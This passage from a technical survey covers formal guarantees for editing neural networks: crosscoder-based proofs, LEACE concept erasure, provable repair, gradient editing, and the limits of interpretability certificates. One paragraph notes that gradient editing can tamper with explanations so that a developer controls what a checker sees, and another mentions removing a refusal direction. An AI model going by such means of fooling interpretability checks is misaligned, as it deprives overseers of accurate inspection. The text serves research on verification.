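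Someone had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, here a dictionary of features covering many layers of a single model. In the main test, on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model, because the errors were too large. One source of error is that several features act on the same neuron at once, and the proof has to allow for their interactions. Penalising these interactions when training the crosscoder helped. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. But the crosscoder also reproduced later layers much less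 accurately than early ones.

### Erasing a concept from a layer

A guarantee about one layer is much easier to obtain. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove exactly when a concept has become invisible to linear classifiers, which can only add up activations with fixed weights. Let $X$ be a model's activation vector for a text and $Z$ a label, such as whether the text describes a woman. No linear classifier can predict $Z$ from $X$ better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every label:

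$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

"Better" here means a lower loss $L$, where $L$ can be any loss that is convex in the prediction, including those usually used to train such classifiers.

The proof is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is simply its prediction at the group's average activation. If $b$ and $V$ are the classifier's constant and weights, then

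$$\mathbb{E}[L(b + VX, i) \mid Z = i] \;\ge\; L(b + V\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i],\, i) = L(b + V\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, i)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from giving the same prediction, $b + V\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, for every text. Using the activations therefore doesn't reduce the classifier's loss. Conversely, if the group averages differ, a classifier can reduce its loss by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

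One consequence is that removing a difference-of-averages direction, as researchers have done for refusal, already meets the condition at the layer where they computed it. LEACE meets it with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - A^{+} P A\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $A$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the edit removes a single direction.

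The team tested LEACE on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies. Classifiers trained on the edited activations could do no better than chance at identifying gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and the edit shrank this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 on average across professions. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the team retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations.

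A gap can survive because the theorem compares averages over all the texts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall guarantee from one that holds within each group that matters for a task. For example, women might score higher than men along some direction among nurses, but lower by the same amount among professors. The overall averages could then be equal, while a linear classifier could still identify gender among nurses.

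### Non-linear readers and later layers

Making the averages equal also doesn't remove information that depends on a combination of activations. Suppose that texts with one label have activations $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, texts with the other have $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and all four pairs are equally common. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so the theorem applies and LEACE would change nothing, but the product of the two activations always identifies the label. A straight line can also put three of the four points on the correct side. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. But the claim that "no linear classifier can recover the concept" is slightly too strong.

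The rest of the network is itself a non-linear reader. In the example, two neurons in the next layer could compute

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\; -x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

which is 1 for the first label and 0 for the second. The concept would then be visible to a linear classifier again, one layer after its removal.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer in turn. Each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive, so they fit each layer's eraser to activations computed with the earlier erasers already applied. They used this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from models with up to 30 billion weights. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a checker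 using that method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

LEACE's guarantee held in every case, but it didn't limit the damage to the model's general ability. It also doesn't prevent neurons from using non-linear traces of the concept when the model computes an answer. The team conjectures that nobody can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. The guarantee also depends on averages over a particular collection of texts, which may differ for new texts.

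### Guaranteed outputs over a region

Computer scientists who verify software have developed another kind of guarantee, which requires no account of what the components do. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, state the problem this way. Given a network $N$ with weights $\theta$, a region $P$ of inputs and a region $Q$ of acceptable outputs, find new weights $\theta'$ that

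$$\text{minimise } \|\theta' - \theta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x; \theta') \in Q \ \text{ for every } x \in P$$

A network with one weight shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output is $wx$, with $w = 2$ and $x$ anywhere between 1 and 2, and must not exceed 3. For any positive $w$, the largest output is $2w$, so the requirement holds for every $x$ in the range if $2w \le 3$, without testing individual values. The smallest sufficient change is to lower $w$ to 1.5.

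In a full network, the method carries upper and lower bounds forward through the layers and expresses them as linear conditions on the new weights. Standard software can then find the smallest change that satisfies these conditions. Because the bounds are loose, the method may miss an edit that would work, but any edit it finds is certain to keep the outputs in $Q$. To keep the conditions linear, the method changes the full weights of only the first layer it edits and only the constant terms of later layers.

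Earlier methods could handle only limited cases. Some gave the exact conditions to a general logic solver, which was too slow for all but small networks. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changed the network's architecture and had to list every piece of the input region where the network is linear. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) kept the architecture but had to list the region's corners. If every value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image can change slightly, the region has $2^{3072}$ corners, about $10^{925}$.

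The new method solved all 423 problems in a benchmark where a network violated one required property, each within 45 seconds. The better of two alternatives, which repeated an ordinary edit until a verifier approved the result, solved 185. Tao and Thakur also edited an image classifier with 17 million weights to recognise 50 foggy images that it had misclassified, along with every slightly altered version of them. The edit succeeded for all 50, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.2% to 75.3%. For a 12-layer BERT that judges whether film reviews are favourable, the method guaranteed the right answer on 66 sentences, even under tiny changes to their numerical representation, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

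Provable edits come with a proof that they took effect across a stated scope, which isn't possible with ROME or MEMIT. The equation $W'k_* = v_*$ is exact for ROME, but it concerns one matrix, and nothing proves that later layers will turn $v_*$ into the new answer for every wording. AlphaEdit's protection of listed facts also covers only the edited matrix. But provable editing doesn't guarantee that behaviour outside the stated scope stays the same, as the lost accuracy on ordinary images shows.

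*Neural network editing* (Fu, 2024) describes repairing a network by changing its function only near the fault, because changing existing weights can affect every input. Tao and Thakur report that REASSURE, a method of this kind that Fu helped develop, is unsound, meaning its guarantee can fail. A more modest approach is to list inputs whose answers must stay the same. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when repairing text classifiers by editing the layer just before the final one. It calculates the edit from an approximation, then confirms on the real network that every listed answer is correct. It also guarantees that an answer won't change under small changes to the activations entering the edited layer, but a small change in wording can alter those activations by much more than the guarantee covers.

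Applying this work to chatbots requires both faster software and mathematical definitions of $P$ and $Q$. "Refuses dangerous requests" doesn't describe a region with flat sides, and Tao and Thakur give safety properties for chatbots as an example of properties that may be hard to define.

A guarantee can also make a bad explanation look good. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents a method for guaranteeing properties of a model's gradients, which researchers often use to show which words influenced an answer. The method edited two language models, with about 1 billion and 1.7 billion weights, so that these explanations closely matched those of larger models on up to 200 sentences. It met every requirement, and accuracy changed little or improved. The paper warns that somebody could use the method to tamper with a model's interpretation. A developer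 could then choose what a checker sees when judging an edit by this kind of explanation.

### Which guarantees need interpretability

Compact proofs are the only guarantees here that become shorter or tighter as the explanation of a model improves. LEACE needs labelled examples of a concept and provable editing needs a formal requirement, but neither requires anyone to understand the network.

| Guarantee | Needs an account of the components | Largest setting tested |
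|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all inputs (compact proofs) | Yes | Whole models on toy tasks, and single layers of a 33-million-weight model |
| No linear classifier beats a constant guess (LEACE) | No | Every layer of a 30-billion-weight model |
| Outputs over a region (provable editing) | No | Image classifiers with up to 52 million weights, and a 12-layer BERT |
| Gradients on listed inputs (gradient editing) | No | A 1.7-billion-weight language model |

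Tools that verify networks have improved quickly, but they still don't work on the models most people use. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that these tools can routinely certify moderately large image networks, but that transformers remain a serious challenge. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such tools to find circuits with provable guarantees, and has the same limit.

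Some interpretability-based edits are guaranteed to leave a model's output unchanged on every prompt that meets a simple condition. If an ablated feature is inactive at every token of a prompt, the added code subtracts nothing, so the edited model gives exactly the same output probabilities as the original. This follows from the form of the edit, whatever the feature represents. A developer can record, for each prompt the model receives in use, whether the edit could have had any effect. Fine-tuning that changes every layer has no comparable condition.

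Interpretability matters when someone wants to describe in words which prompts an edit can affect. If a feature's label is "biological weapons", a checker might conclude that editing it can't affect a prompt about a recipe and will affect one about growing a pathogen. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reason to doubt the second conclusion. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap, averaged over layers, could fall to 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders and to 0.37 for GPT-2's. In one example, features for growing a pathogen were replaced by features for workplace culture. Part of the change came from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predicted next word changed for 21% of such replacements.

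Ladner and Althoff also calculated certified limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from the real activations near a given sentence. The gap grew in later layers. Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the certified limit by about 90%, but they still could not prove that more than two or three of the top 20 features would stay active when the wording changed. Because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, each certificate covers one layer and a set of activations built from sampled rewordings of one sentence.
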